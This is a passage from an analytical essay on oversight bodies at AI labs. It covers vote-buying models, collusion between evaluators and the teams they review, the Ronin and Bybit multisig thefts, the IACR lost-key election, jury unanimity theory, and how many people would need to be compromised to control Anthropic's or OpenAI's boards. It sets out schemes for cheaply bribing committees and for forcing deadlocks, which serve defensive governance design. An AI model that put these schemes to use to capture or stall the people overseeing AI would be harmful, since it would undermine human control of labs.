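|---|---|---|
| Both no | Nothing changes | Gain 1 cent |
| One yes, one no | Nothing changes | Lose $1 million, receive $1 million and 1 cent |
| Both yes | Lose $1 million | Lose $1 million, gain 1 cent |

Voting yes is better by a cent in every row. All three therefore vote yes, so the proposal passes with one more vote than it needs and no single vote is decisive. The developer pays three cents for a decision that costs the neighbours $3 million.

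The bribery scheme works even if the members don't know about each other's offers. Talking beforehand doesn't help unless they can make binding agreements, because each member still gains a cent by breaking a promise to vote no. A larger committee is no safer. The briber only has to make the offer to one more person than the threshold, so that no single bribed member's vote changes the result. On a seven-member board that decides by majority, that means five people.

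The trick fails if the decision has to be unanimous. Every yes vote is then decisive, so the developer has to pay all three neighbours in full. It also fails if the votes are secret, because the developer can't tell whose vote was decisive. She can still promise to pay if the proposal passes, but to be confident of winning she has to compensate a majority.

| Who decides | Approximate cost of a bad decision that harms each person by $1 million |
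|---|---|
| One person | $1 million |
| Two of three, votes visible to the briber | 3 cents |
| Two of three, secret votes | $2 million |
| All three must agree | $3 million |

Requiring unanimity makes approvals as expensive as possible to buy, but it also makes refusals almost free. Suppose a lab's directors must all agree to withdraw a dangerous model, and somebody wants to keep it on the market. That person can promise two directors a cent each for voting no, plus full compensation to either one who turns out to be the only opponent. Both vote no, and since neither is the only opponent, no compensation is due and blocking the withdrawal costs two cents.

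Dal Bó's alternative lets members switch to unanimity when they suspect that someone is trying to buy the vote. They vote on the switch secretly, before they vote on the proposal. With three members, the briber has to compensate all three if any one of them can trigger the switch, two if two must agree to it, and only one if all three must agree. But letting any member trigger it gives every member a veto over every proposal, which Dal Bó thought would make a real committee "quite ineffective".

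### Would this work on a board?

The model assumes that directors believe the briber completely, but few would believe a stranger who offered them $1 million on such complicated terms. It also assumes that there is only one briber. If a rival makes offers too, cheap capture can become impossible, although it may remain possible if entering the contest costs the rival something.

But the reasoning depends on people believing that the proposal will pass whatever they do, not on the cents, and a persuasive executive can create that belief without a contract. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses testimony that the US union leader Jimmy Hoffa tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. In that paper's model, bribing more than a bare majority makes each member less likely to be decisive, so each accepts a smaller bribe. The equivalent on a lab's board would be telling each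 director that the others have agreed and that only that director's own relationship with the company is still in question.

Conscience and reputation make bribery harder. Dal Bó adds a personal harm that a member suffers from voting for a bad proposal, even if the vote changes nothing. Suppose each member would need $500,000 to make up for this harm. With public votes, the briber has to pay each of the three members that amount, or $1.5 million in total. With secret votes, outsiders can only blame the whole committee when a bad proposal passes, and the price is $3 million, so secrecy still gives more protection.

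The advantage disappears once the personal cost is more than twice the harm from the decision. Public votes are then just as expensive to buy, and they show who should lose their seat. This depends on an audience that can recognise a bad vote. If the people who judge a lab's directors care mostly about revenue, making votes public could lead them to reward the wrong ones.

Signed resolutions and detailed minutes help protect a board against equivocation, but they also give a briber proof of how each director voted. Hirt's thesis describes electronic voting systems that are receipt-free, meaning that voters can't prove how they voted even if they want to. A board that has to sign its decisions can't have this property, except perhaps in a preliminary secret vote.

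The worst arrangement lets the briber see individual votes but hides them from the people who might punish a bad vote. Dal Bó notes that if a briber has a spy in a secret ballot, making the votes public is better. A lab would be in that position if an executive were applying the pressure and executives could read the minutes but trustees couldn't.

Paying directors more may not help. Dal Bó's working paper *Bribing Voters* (2000, revised 2003) points out that a well-paid official has more to lose and so costs more to bribe, but that this need not hold for a committee whose members each expect their own vote not to matter. Directors who would refuse any offer are more useful. If the lab can count on a minority of directors to refuse, a threshold high enough to require at least one of their votes prevents cheap capture without requiring unanimity. With two such directors out of seven, a 6-of-7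 rule would be enough.

### When the overseer and the overseen agree

Collusion can happen entirely within an organisation. In a 1986 article on hierarchies and bureaucracies, the economist Jean Tirole studied an organisation with three levels: an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the worker that the owner would want to see. The supervisor cannot forge this evidence but can hide it, and the worker may be willing to pay the supervisor to do so.

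In Tirole's model, the owner can prevent the deal by rewarding the supervisor for evidence the worker wants to suppress. The reward must be at least as large as the best bribe the worker could offer. This makes honest supervision more expensive, and an owner who ignores the possibility of collusion will overestimate how much the supervisor's reports are worth.

An evaluator who tests a model for the team that built it is in the supervisor's position. The team can offer future projects, a good reference or an easier working life, and none of these looks like a bribe. If the evaluator's bonus also depends on the launch, the lab itself is paying the evaluator to stay silent. The team's request and the evaluator's approval then count as only one independent judgment, although the rule requires two.

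Tirole's remedy is hard to apply in full because a large reward for finding problems may encourage evaluators to exaggerate them. Exaggeration is easier in AI safety than in Tirole's model, where nobody can forge evidence. A lab could start by giving the team under review no say in the evaluator's pay, promotion or next assignment.

### Ronin: nine keys and one company

Cryptocurrency systems use approval thresholds much like a board's, with digital signatures instead of votes, and thieves constantly try to defeat them. In March 2022, attackers robbed the Ronin bridge, which players of the online game Axie Infinity used to move money between the game's own network and the much larger Ethereum network.

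A withdrawal from the bridge needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators, so in theory the bridge could tolerate four compromised validators. But Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company's account of the theft, attackers compromised one employee through targeted phishing and used that access to reach all four.

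The attackers still needed a fifth signature. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had asked the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran one of the other validators, for help with a surge of users. The DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled the permission, so the attackers could get the DAO's signature through Sky Mavis's systems.

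On 23 March the attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar. The total was worth $625 million, according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

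The bridge was weak even before the DAO's permission if its validators are counted in groups. Sky Mavis and any one other validator could force a withdrawal, so an attacker needed two successful break-ins instead of five. The forgotten permission reduced this to one. A list of groups made in October 2021 would have been out of date a month later, and one based on the official arrangements in January 2022 would have missed the permission.

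Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) blamed the small number of validators for the attack, and the company planned to expand to 21 and eventually to more than 100. Adding validators helps only if different organisations run them. With nine independent validators, the attackers would have had to break into five organisations, but a single break-in might have compromised all of a hundred validators on Sky Mavis's own systems.

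The company also raised the threshold from five signatures to eight. The attackers' five signatures would no longer have been enough, but two unavailable validators could now stop every withdrawal. Ronin had chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network.

### Bybit: honest signers and a false screen

In February 2025, thieves stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without needing to control the people who signed its transactions. Bybit kept part of its ether in a wallet that needed approval from at least three people, according to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. These signers approved transactions through a web page run by another company, Safe.

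Sygnia, a security firm that investigated for Bybit, found that the attackers had apparently taken over the computer of a developer at Safe (quoted in The Block, *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*). From there they could change the web page. The investigators dated the change to 19 February at 15:29 UTC (quoted in The Daily Hodl, 2025). The new code targeted Bybit's wallet and was designed to wait for the exchange's next transaction.

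Two days later, the signers met online to make a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets. The page showed them the transfer they expected, but the transaction they signed gave control of the wallet to the attackers, who stole about $1.5 billion.

Every signer was honest, and every signature was genuine. A higher threshold would not have helped, because the same page would have deceived the additional signers too. Even unanimity, the strongest defence against a briber, would have failed. In Hirt and Maurer's terms, one group on the list contained everybody, and no voting rule can protect against that.

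A signer who had checked the transaction with different software might have noticed that it was not a transfer. AI labs can use the same precaution. If everyone who approves a release reads the test results on one internal dashboard, at least one of them should get the results directly from the evaluators and confirm through a separate system which model the approval covers. That person also needs the power to stop the release, because under a 3-of-5 rule four deceived colleagues would outvote them.

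## When does a high approval threshold leave a lab unable to act?

An overseer who checks the evidence independently and can stop a release may protect a lab from a dashboard that shows false information, but can also block every good release. If approval must be unanimous, any overseer can block a release, even just by being ill, travelling or locked out of an account. If each of seven overseers is independently available 95% of the time, all seven are available for only about 70% of decisions.

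### The cryptologists' lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) is a scholarly society for people who study encryption. In 2025 its members had to elect three directors and four officers, and the society scheduled online voting from 17 October to 16 November (IACR, 2025). It used Helios, a voting system that keeps ballots encrypted and lets voters check the count.

The three members of the election committee were trustees, each holding part of the key needed to decrypt the result. In a statement on 21 November, IACR (2025) explained that all three had to contribute so that no two could collude to read the votes. But one trustee had irretrievably lost a private key, which the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two had uploaded their shares, but without the third nobody could find out who had won.

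The association declared the election void and started a new one the same day, with the same candidates and electoral roll. Members had until 20 December to vote again. Moti Yung, whose key was missing according to heise online's *WTF*, resigned as a trustee, and the association's president, Michel Abdalla, replaced him. The association also promised the trustees a written procedure and changed the rule so that any two of the three keys would be enough.

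As heise online observed, the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Their first rule kept the votes secret even if two trustees were dishonest, but it couldn't tolerate a single lost key. The new rule tolerates one dishonest trustee and one lost key. Backing up each key share would also have saved the election, but a thief could have stolen the backups.

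Nothing suggests that the loss was deliberate. But in a similar election, a trustee who expected a candidate they opposed to win could force a rerun by claiming to have lost a key. The association could repeat its vote with a delay of about a month, but a lab that needs unanimous approval to repair a system under attack may have less than a day to act.

### Empty seats and recusals

A moderate approval threshold can become a requirement for unanimity when members are missing. Suppose a board of seven needs five votes to act. With everyone present, it can still act if two members refuse to approve anything. Each vacancy or recusal reduces that number by one, so with two members missing, the other five must all agree. With three missing, the board can't act at all.

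A board could instead require a majority of the directors who attend. This makes deadlock less likely but weakens the protection against wrongful approval. Approval takes four votes when all seven directors attend but only three when four attend, so an adversary gains by keeping honest directors away.

The usual rule in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter combines the two approaches by requiring a majority of all seats for a quorum and a majority of the directors present for a decision. If three of seven seats are empty, all four remaining directors have to attend, and any one of them can prevent a meeting by not attending.

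When vacancies leave a board without a quorum, the remaining directors can normally fill the empty seats by majority vote. Under section 223 of the Delaware Code, a sole remaining director can fill them alone. This lets the board act again, but it also lets a compromised director choose the new members. If fewer than half the seats are occupied, shareholders with at least 10% of the relevant votes can ask a court to order an election instead.

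A separate rule applies when directors recuse themselves. Suppose a lab wants to buy computing power from a company in which some of the lab's directors own shares. One way to protect the deal from a legal challenge is to disclose the conflict and get approval from a majority of the disinterested directors, even if there are too few of them for a quorum. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve the deal, and if the committee has only two members, either can block it.

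### Many to start, few to stop

One threshold for every decision makes sense only if the two possible errors are about equally bad. Suppose a wrongful approval would cost A and a wrongful block would cost B. Approving is worthwhile only if the probability that the action is safe is greater than

A / (A + B).

If publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as withholding those of a safe one, the overseers should be at least 99% sure that the model is safe before they publish. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, but a lab that waits can still publish them later.

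For a pause, by contrast, failing to act is the worse mistake. If leaving a dangerous model in service would be nine times as bad as a needless three-day pause, the lab should pause once the chance of danger exceeds 10%. The evidence will usually still be disputed at that point, so a lab that needs most overseers to agree will pause too late.

A lab with seven overseers could therefore use two thresholds.

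| Action | Approvals needed | Compromised overseers needed to force it | Compromised overseers needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish model weights | 6 of 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Pause a deployed model | 2 of 7 | 2 | 6 |

Letting any two of the seven people pause a model is the same as requiring six of them to accept keeping it in service. So both rows make the dangerous outcome hard to obtain, although one has a high threshold and the other a low one.

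The option that is easiest to take has to be the safe one, and stopping isn't always safe. An overseer who can block any change to a running system could hold up an urgent security repair, and one who can stop any part of it could switch off the filter that screens requests for help with weapons. A lab should decide in advance which state each system can safely be left in for a few days.

### An easy stop as a weapon

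A rule that lets any one overseer halt a lab's service is easy to abuse. A competitor could pay an overseer to halt the service on the day of a launch, or a criminal could threaten to halt it unless the lab pays. If each of seven overseers has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 30%. Requiring two overseers to agree lowers the chance that compromised overseers could force a stop to 4.4%, and requiring three lowers it to 0.4%.

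Requiring two votes to pause a model is a reasonable compromise when a false alarm does little harm, but those two voters can prolong the pause without having to justify it. If restarting the model takes six votes out of seven, they can keep it stopped forever by refusing to approve the restart.

A time limit prevents a few compromised overseers from prolonging a pause indefinitely. For example, a pause might end after 72 hours unless four of the seven overseers vote to extend it. Two compromised overseers can then cause three days of disruption, but they need two more votes to continue. The rules must also prevent them from starting a new pause on the same evidence, or they could pause work again every time the limit expires.

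Somebody who wants a dangerous model back in service can try to exploit the time limit by keeping the larger group from voting before the pause runs out. Under a 4-of-7 rule, they would have to corrupt or delay four overseers. The lab can make this harder by scheduling the review as soon as the pause begins.

A signed record of who stopped what, when and on what evidence exposes repeated abuse and gives the lab grounds to remove the person responsible. But if overseers expect punishment for every false alarm, they will hesitate when the evidence is uncertain, which is when an early pause is most useful. Reviewers should therefore judge a stop by what the overseer knew at the time, not by whether the danger turned out to be real.

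### Rules for breaking a deadlock

A group needs a default, which is a rule for what happens if its members can't agree. The simplest default is to leave things as they are. Others give somebody a tie-breaking vote, bring in substitutes or impose an outcome after a deadline.

A Delaware company's charter can give some directors more votes than others. On a board of six, giving the chair two votes prevents three-three ties. But the chair and two colleagues can then force a decision that would otherwise need four people, so the chair becomes the most valuable person to corrupt.

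Substitutes help when somebody is absent or has a conflict of interest. A Delaware board can name alternates for its committees in advance. The company's bylaws can also let the committee members who are present choose a replacement by unanimous vote, even if they are too few for a quorum. If only one member of a three-person committee is present, that member alone picks the replacement. Naming alternates in advance is safer, because an adversary can't influence the choice by keeping members away from a meeting.

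Deadlines are the riskiest of these defaults because people can benefit from causing the delay. In a hypothetical lab, seven directors need five votes to decide whether to release a model. If they reach no decision within 14 days, the chief executive decides. The chief executive wants to release a model that four directors consider dangerous, and has won over the other three.

The three are two votes short of approving the release, but the four can't reject it either, because rejection also needs five votes. The three ask for more data, propose amendments and vote against every motion, and on the fifteenth day the chief executive releases the model.

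A 5-of-7 rule is supposed to prevent a wrongful approval even when four directors are compromised. Here, three compromised directors and the chief executive are enough to defeat that safeguard. A higher threshold would make the problem worse.

| Votes needed out of 7 | Directors needed to win the vote | Directors needed to cause a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
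| 7 | 7 | 1 |

In general, people who want the default outcome need only enough votes to block the alternative. For example, if a model will be released unless the directors unanimously vote to stop it, any one director can ensure its release by refusing to vote against it.

The lab could fix this by making the default "no release". The three directors would then gain nothing by stalling, but anyone who wanted to block a good model could do so by stalling. The default should be the outcome that does the least harm when it is wrong, and the decision shouldn't pass to anyone with a stake in the result. Anthropic's rules include both a tie-break and a default that involves its founders, so who benefits from a deadlock matters for real labs too.

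Sometimes the default when a vote fails is to keep the existing board. Delaware directors stay in office until their successors are elected, so a failed election benefits the incumbents. FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election of Quorum* describes a family company whose shareholders could not agree on any directors in 1998, so all nine incumbents stayed on. The five outside directors left the following year, leaving four siblings in charge. Two of them refused to attend the next annual meeting, so it had to be cancelled, and the other two went to court.

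### When a court takes over

The siblings who sued wanted the court to appoint a custodian to keep the deadlocked company running. Any shareholder can ask for one under section 226 of the Delaware Code. To appoint a custodian because of a deadlock among directors, the court must find that the directors are too divided to reach the required vote, that the shareholders can't end the division, and that the business is suffering or faces irreparable harm as a result.

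A court may not step in quickly even when a company is clearly deadlocked. *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company* (2014) reports a case in which both the two-member board and the shareholders were deadlocked, but the court refused to appoint a custodian before trial. The law firm Morris James describes another case, in which a six-member board was deadlocked while the company was close to collapse. The court in that case appointed a custodian who could act as a director and break the tie.

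The best-known example is TransPerfect, a translation company with more than 3,500 employees. Its founders, Philip Shawe and Elizabeth Elting, were its only two directors. Shawe and his mother held half the shares, and Elting held the other half. *Shawe v. Elting* (Seitz, 2017), the majority opinion of Delaware's Supreme Court, recounted the trial court's findings of "mutual hostaging", in which the founders held up each other's plans for hiring, pay, offices and acquisitions. Acquisitions had generally brought in 16.5% to 20% of annual revenue, but the company had made none since 2013.

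Elting asked for a custodian in May 2014. The trial judge considered doing nothing, but that would have let the harm continue. He also considered appointing a custodian as a third director, but because the founders were young, the court might have had to supervise the company for decades. In August 2015 he ordered a custodian to sell the company, although it was profitable, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in February 2017. According to TransPerfect, the sale valued the company at $770 million and gave Shawe full control.

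Shawe does not seem to have used the deadlock to win the company, although the trial court found that he wanted to "create constant pain" for Elting until she agreed to his plans. According to a later opinion from Delaware Courts, Elting supported the order to sell, and Shawe fought it in a campaign of lawsuits. The sale eventually gave him control. Courts have so much discretion that neither side can be sure who will benefit, so there is less incentive to force a deadlock when a court would appoint a custodian than when power would automatically pass to a known person.

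The process is also slow. Elting waited 15 months for the first ruling, and a lab might release several models in that time. A custodian can rescue a company from a long feud, but a lab needs its own default for decisions that must be made within days.

### Why unanimous approval can be less careful

High thresholds are supposed to make up for these problems by preventing wrongful approvals, but they can have the opposite effect. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that requiring more jurors to agree before a conviction can make wrongful convictions more likely, even if every juror is honest. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, one of several works to examine this result, explains that anyone who thinks convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty will naturally want a higher requirement.

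The argument applies to a lab as well as a jury. Suppose seven honest overseers are considering a model that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. They all want to approve the model only if they are at least 90% sure it is safe, and approval must be unanimous.

An overseer whose test gives a warning may reason that her vote matters only if the other six approve, since otherwise the model is blocked anyway. If the others vote according to their tests, six approvals mean six clean results. Each clean result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by four, and each warning divides them by four. With six clean results and one warning, the odds are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, so she should approve despite her own result.

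The other overseers can reason in the same way. But if they all approved whatever their tests showed, their approvals would contain no information and she would have to trust her own warning. In the equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing strategy, an overseer who gets a warning approves with some probability σ. At this value, learning that all the others approved would leave her exactly 90% sure that the model is safe, or at odds of 9 to 1:

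(0.2 / 0.8) × [(0.8 + 0.2σ) / (0.2 + 0.8σ)]⁶ = 9.

This gives σ ≈ 0.35, so about a third of overseers who get a warning approve anyway.

| Rule and behaviour | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7, everyone follows their own test | 0.001% | 79% |
| 7 of 7, strategic voting | 0.6% | 62% |
| 5 of 7, everyone follows their own test | 0.5% | 15% |

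Under the 5-of-7 rule, overseers also do best by following their own tests. If exactly four of the others approve, an overseer's own clean result makes the model 98% likely to be safe, while a warning leaves it at 80%, which is too low to approve it. The lower threshold therefore blocks dangerous models slightly more often and approves safe ones far more often.

Adding people doesn't solve the problem with unanimity. In this example, the chance of approving a dangerous model under unanimity approaches about 0.8% as the group grows, whereas it approaches zero under a rule that requires five-sevenths of the votes.

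### Do real groups behave like this?

The result depends on overseers having the same goals and independent evidence, considering when their vote would decide the outcome, and not talking before they vote. It also depends on refusals being final. Many labs could easily change the last two conditions by letting overseers share their test results before voting or run more tests when they disagree.

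Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* examines both changes separately for juries. In one model, a divided jury leads to a mistrial, and the case can be tried again. In the other, jurors can talk before they vote. Coughlan found that in each case jurors will often do best to vote honestly, and that unanimity can then protect the innocent, as people expect it to.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested the theory on groups of three and six people, with majority and unanimity rules and with and without discussion. Under unanimity, many people did vote for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the prediction. The experiment therefore gives a lab no reason to expect that unanimity will make wrongful approvals more common overall.

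Discussion helps only if people reveal what they know. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quoted Feddersen as saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". A lab can reduce its dependence on discussion by having each overseer record their evidence and doubts before seeing anyone else's vote, so that any warning stays on record even if the overseer then approves for strategic reasons.

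Compromised overseers make unanimity harder to interpret. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to an acquittal. If someone may have captured the judges, complete agreement can reflect pressure rather than strong evidence, while a dissenting vote shows that at least one judge felt free to disagree. If a lab copied the rule exactly, an adversary who controlled every vote could easily defeat it by telling one accomplice to vote no. But when seven overseers approve a risky release and none records a doubt, the lab could reasonably ask someone outside the group to check the evidence.

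## How many people would have to be compromised to control a lab's board?

An approval threshold protects a board against dishonest directors, but somebody chooses those directors and can often dismiss them. An attacker could therefore take over the board by compromising whoever holds that power, which may be easier than corrupting the directors.

### Counting through every route

To find the weakest point in a structure with several bodies, an analyst can go through four steps:

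1. List the members of each body and the number of votes it needs.
2. Note who appoints and removes those members, and how quickly they can do it.
3. Find the smallest forcing set and blocking set for each decision, including groups that would replace overseers instead of corrupting them.
4. Count anyone who sits on two bodies only once.

Suppose five trustees elect all seven directors of a lab and can replace them at any time, and both groups decide by majority. An adversary could control the board by corrupting either four directors or three trustees, who would replace the honest directors with accomplices. The trustees are meant to guard the board, but they reduce the minimum number of people an adversary must corrupt from four to three.

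If each of the twelve people had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of a compromised majority would be about 0.02% for the directors and 0.12% for the trustees. Adding the trustees would therefore make a takeover about seven times as likely.

In general, let k be the number of votes the board needs, a the number of appointers who can decide an appointment, and m the number of seats they fill. The size of the smallest forcing set is

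min(k, a + max(0, k − m)).

The first term is the number of directors an attacker would have to corrupt to control the board directly. The second is the number of appointers the attacker would have to corrupt, plus any directors still needed for a majority. If five trustees filled only two of the seven seats, an attacker would have to corrupt three trustees and two more directors, or five people in all. Corrupting a majority of the directors would take only four, so the trustees wouldn't make the board easier to control.

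Appointers also make some attacks harder. If an adversary has corrupted four directors, honest trustees can replace them unless the adversary corrupts three trustees as well. This helps against a board that misbehaves for months, but not against a decision that takes effect the same day, such as sending model weights to another company. An adversary who tries to replace directors also needs time, and companies listed in the US must generally report a change of directors within four business days, which gives honest people some warning.

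### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that shareholders elect three of the seven directors in a general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, a right it has held since February.

The trust started with much less power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the trustees elected one of five directors, rising in stages to three. When they had one seat, three corrupt trustees would have needed two more directors, or five people in total, so corrupting three directors would have been easier. With four seats out of seven, three trustees could take over the board alone if nothing else limited their choice of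 directors.

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke used to chair the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. Their different careers and employers make it less likely that one event would compromise all of them.

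Anthropic's registration statement gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes. Apart from the few decisions that need their approval, the trustees have to act through the directors they elect. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust's power more broadly, as the ability to stop company decisions.

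Assuming the trustees elect directors by majority, it takes three of them to force a choice, whether the trust has four members or five. With one seat vacant, two of the four trustees can prevent the trust from electing or removing anyone, but it would take three if all five seats were filled.

Three corrupt trustees could also entrench themselves by replacing the other trustees with allies when their terms run out, which would happen within a year. An honest majority can use the same rule to get rid of a corrupt trustee, but people outside the trust have few ways to correct a corrupt majority. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the guardians Unilever accepted for its Ben & Jerry's ice cream brand could do as they liked and "couldn't easily be removed".

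### The seat that needs a second approval

A rule about one board seat removes the advantage of seeking control of Anthropic through its trust, which would otherwise take three trustees instead of four directors. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this seat or to let the trust remove the designated director without cause. If the committee refuses, the employees vote on the matter.

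The trust can therefore fill only three seats without anyone's agreement, one short of a majority. In the formula, m falls from four to three, and controlling the board through the trust takes four people (three trustees and one director) instead of three, which is no easier than corrupting four directors. Removing a director for misconduct doesn't need the committee's approval, so corrupt trustees could still try to remove the designated director by alleging it, but the director could challenge the allegation in court.

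Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. For the designated seat, this requires the committee to reject the trust's decision and the employees to side with the committee. That rule doesn't apply to the other three seats. If founders and employees could overrule the trust on all four, a majority of each group could control the entire board, leaving the trust with little power.

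The charter before the flotation gave the trust more protection. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in that charter that would let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares.

The committee that can reject the trust's choice isn't independent of the founders, because one of them, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, sits on it. Nasdaq, which lists Anthropic, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and that it used the exemption to put Amodei on the committee.

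Employees hold Class E shares, which carry no right to profits and which they can vote only on certain matters. Founders don't receive them, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that employees lose them if they join a rival. Bribing a large workforce individually would be difficult, but one threat could influence many employees because they share an employer and often own stock in it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave when its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, according to Fortune. An employee vote therefore helps protect against a secret plot by trustees, but less against a popular executive.

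### Empty seats and a casting vote

In early October 2026, Anthropic's board had only six directors, because Jay Kreps had resigned from one of the trust's seats in May. According to loops, the trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

If the directors tied, the chief executive could cast the deciding vote, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. With that vote, he needed only two other directors to win. The three directors elected by shareholders could have outvoted all three of the trust's directors, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority.

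The seat was still empty in late October, and the company adopted a new charter when it went public. The table shows the smallest number of directors who can pass a motion with and without a casting vote. It assumes Delaware's usual quorum, which is four directors for this board, and approval by a majority of those present.

| Directors present | No casting vote | Chief executive has a casting vote |
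|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3, including the chief executive |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2, including the chief executive |

Three directors can commit the company at a meeting with minimum attendance. If the new charter keeps the casting vote, the chief executive and one ally can do it. If the quorum were the lowest that Delaware allows, three directors could hold a meeting and any two of them could commit the company.

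This would be hard for an adversary to exploit if the honest directors were alert. When only four directors attend, any one of them can end the quorum by leaving, so the adversary would have to keep the others away and also convince the honest directors in the room that the meeting was routine. Requiring a majority of all seven seats for the most serious decisions would prevent the attack.

The vacancy also makes the board easier to paralyse. Any three of six directors can deny it a quorum by staying away, whereas it would take four of seven. Even a casting vote wouldn't help without a quorum.

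### Seven founders and one share

The three seats that the trust doesn't fill depend on the founders, who have 50.1% of the general vote through a Class F share held by Founder LLC. Popular AI lists Founder LLC's members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not among them.

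The founders decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four of them can fill the three seats. To control the board, those four would also need one of the trust's directors, which makes five people. Corrupting four directors is still easier because it takes fewer people, so the founders' share doesn't reduce the minimum number who would have to be compromised. But if the founders already agree on something, they need to win over only one of the trust's directors.

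Under Delaware law, some decisions, such as mergers, normally require approval from both the board and shareholders with a majority of the voting power. Getting both approvals would take four directors and four founders, but Dario and Daniela Amodei belong to both groups, so six people would be enough.

If no majority of the founders supports a position, the Class F votes follow the split among the ordinary Class A shares, which carry the other 49.9% of the vote, so disagreement among the founders doesn't cause a deadlock. To trigger this rule, an adversary has to corrupt four of the seven founders when the honest ones all agree, but only one when the other six are divided three against three.

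A split would therefore benefit anyone with a large block of Class A votes. Lichtenberg puts each founder's own holding at about 240 million Class A shares. According to Rijo, Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, which can't revoke the arrangement. These votes could change the result only if the founders were divided.

The arrangement weakens as founders leave. The Class F share disappears only after the number of founders in the LLC has been below three for 90 days.

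| Founders remaining | Founders needed to control 50.1% of the general vote |
|---|---|
| 7 or 6 | 4 |
| 5 or 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

If each founder had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of a compromised majority would rise from 0.02% with seven founders to 0.7% with three. During the final 90 days, one or two founders might hold the majority, unless the founders' agreement prevents it. A safer rule would reduce the share's voting power with each departure.

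The seven are also less independent than the table assumes. Two are siblings. Each founder held 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the remaining 20% would still give all seven a strong reason to protect the share price.

Once the Class F share is gone, the ordinary shareholders will elect the three directors and the trust will still elect the majority. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors will face election each year. This would slow a hostile buyer, but also honest shareholders who wanted to replace a compromised director.

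### OpenAI's overlapping boards

Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has had the right to appoint all the directors of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business, and to replace them at any time. Investors and employees owned about three-quarters of the company after the restructuring, but they couldn't elect its directors.

At the end of 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them, including Sam Altman, were the company's entire board. If every director was present and a simple majority decided, it would have taken four people to control the company's board and five to control the Foundation's. The Foundation therefore didn't reduce the minimum number of people needed to force a decision.

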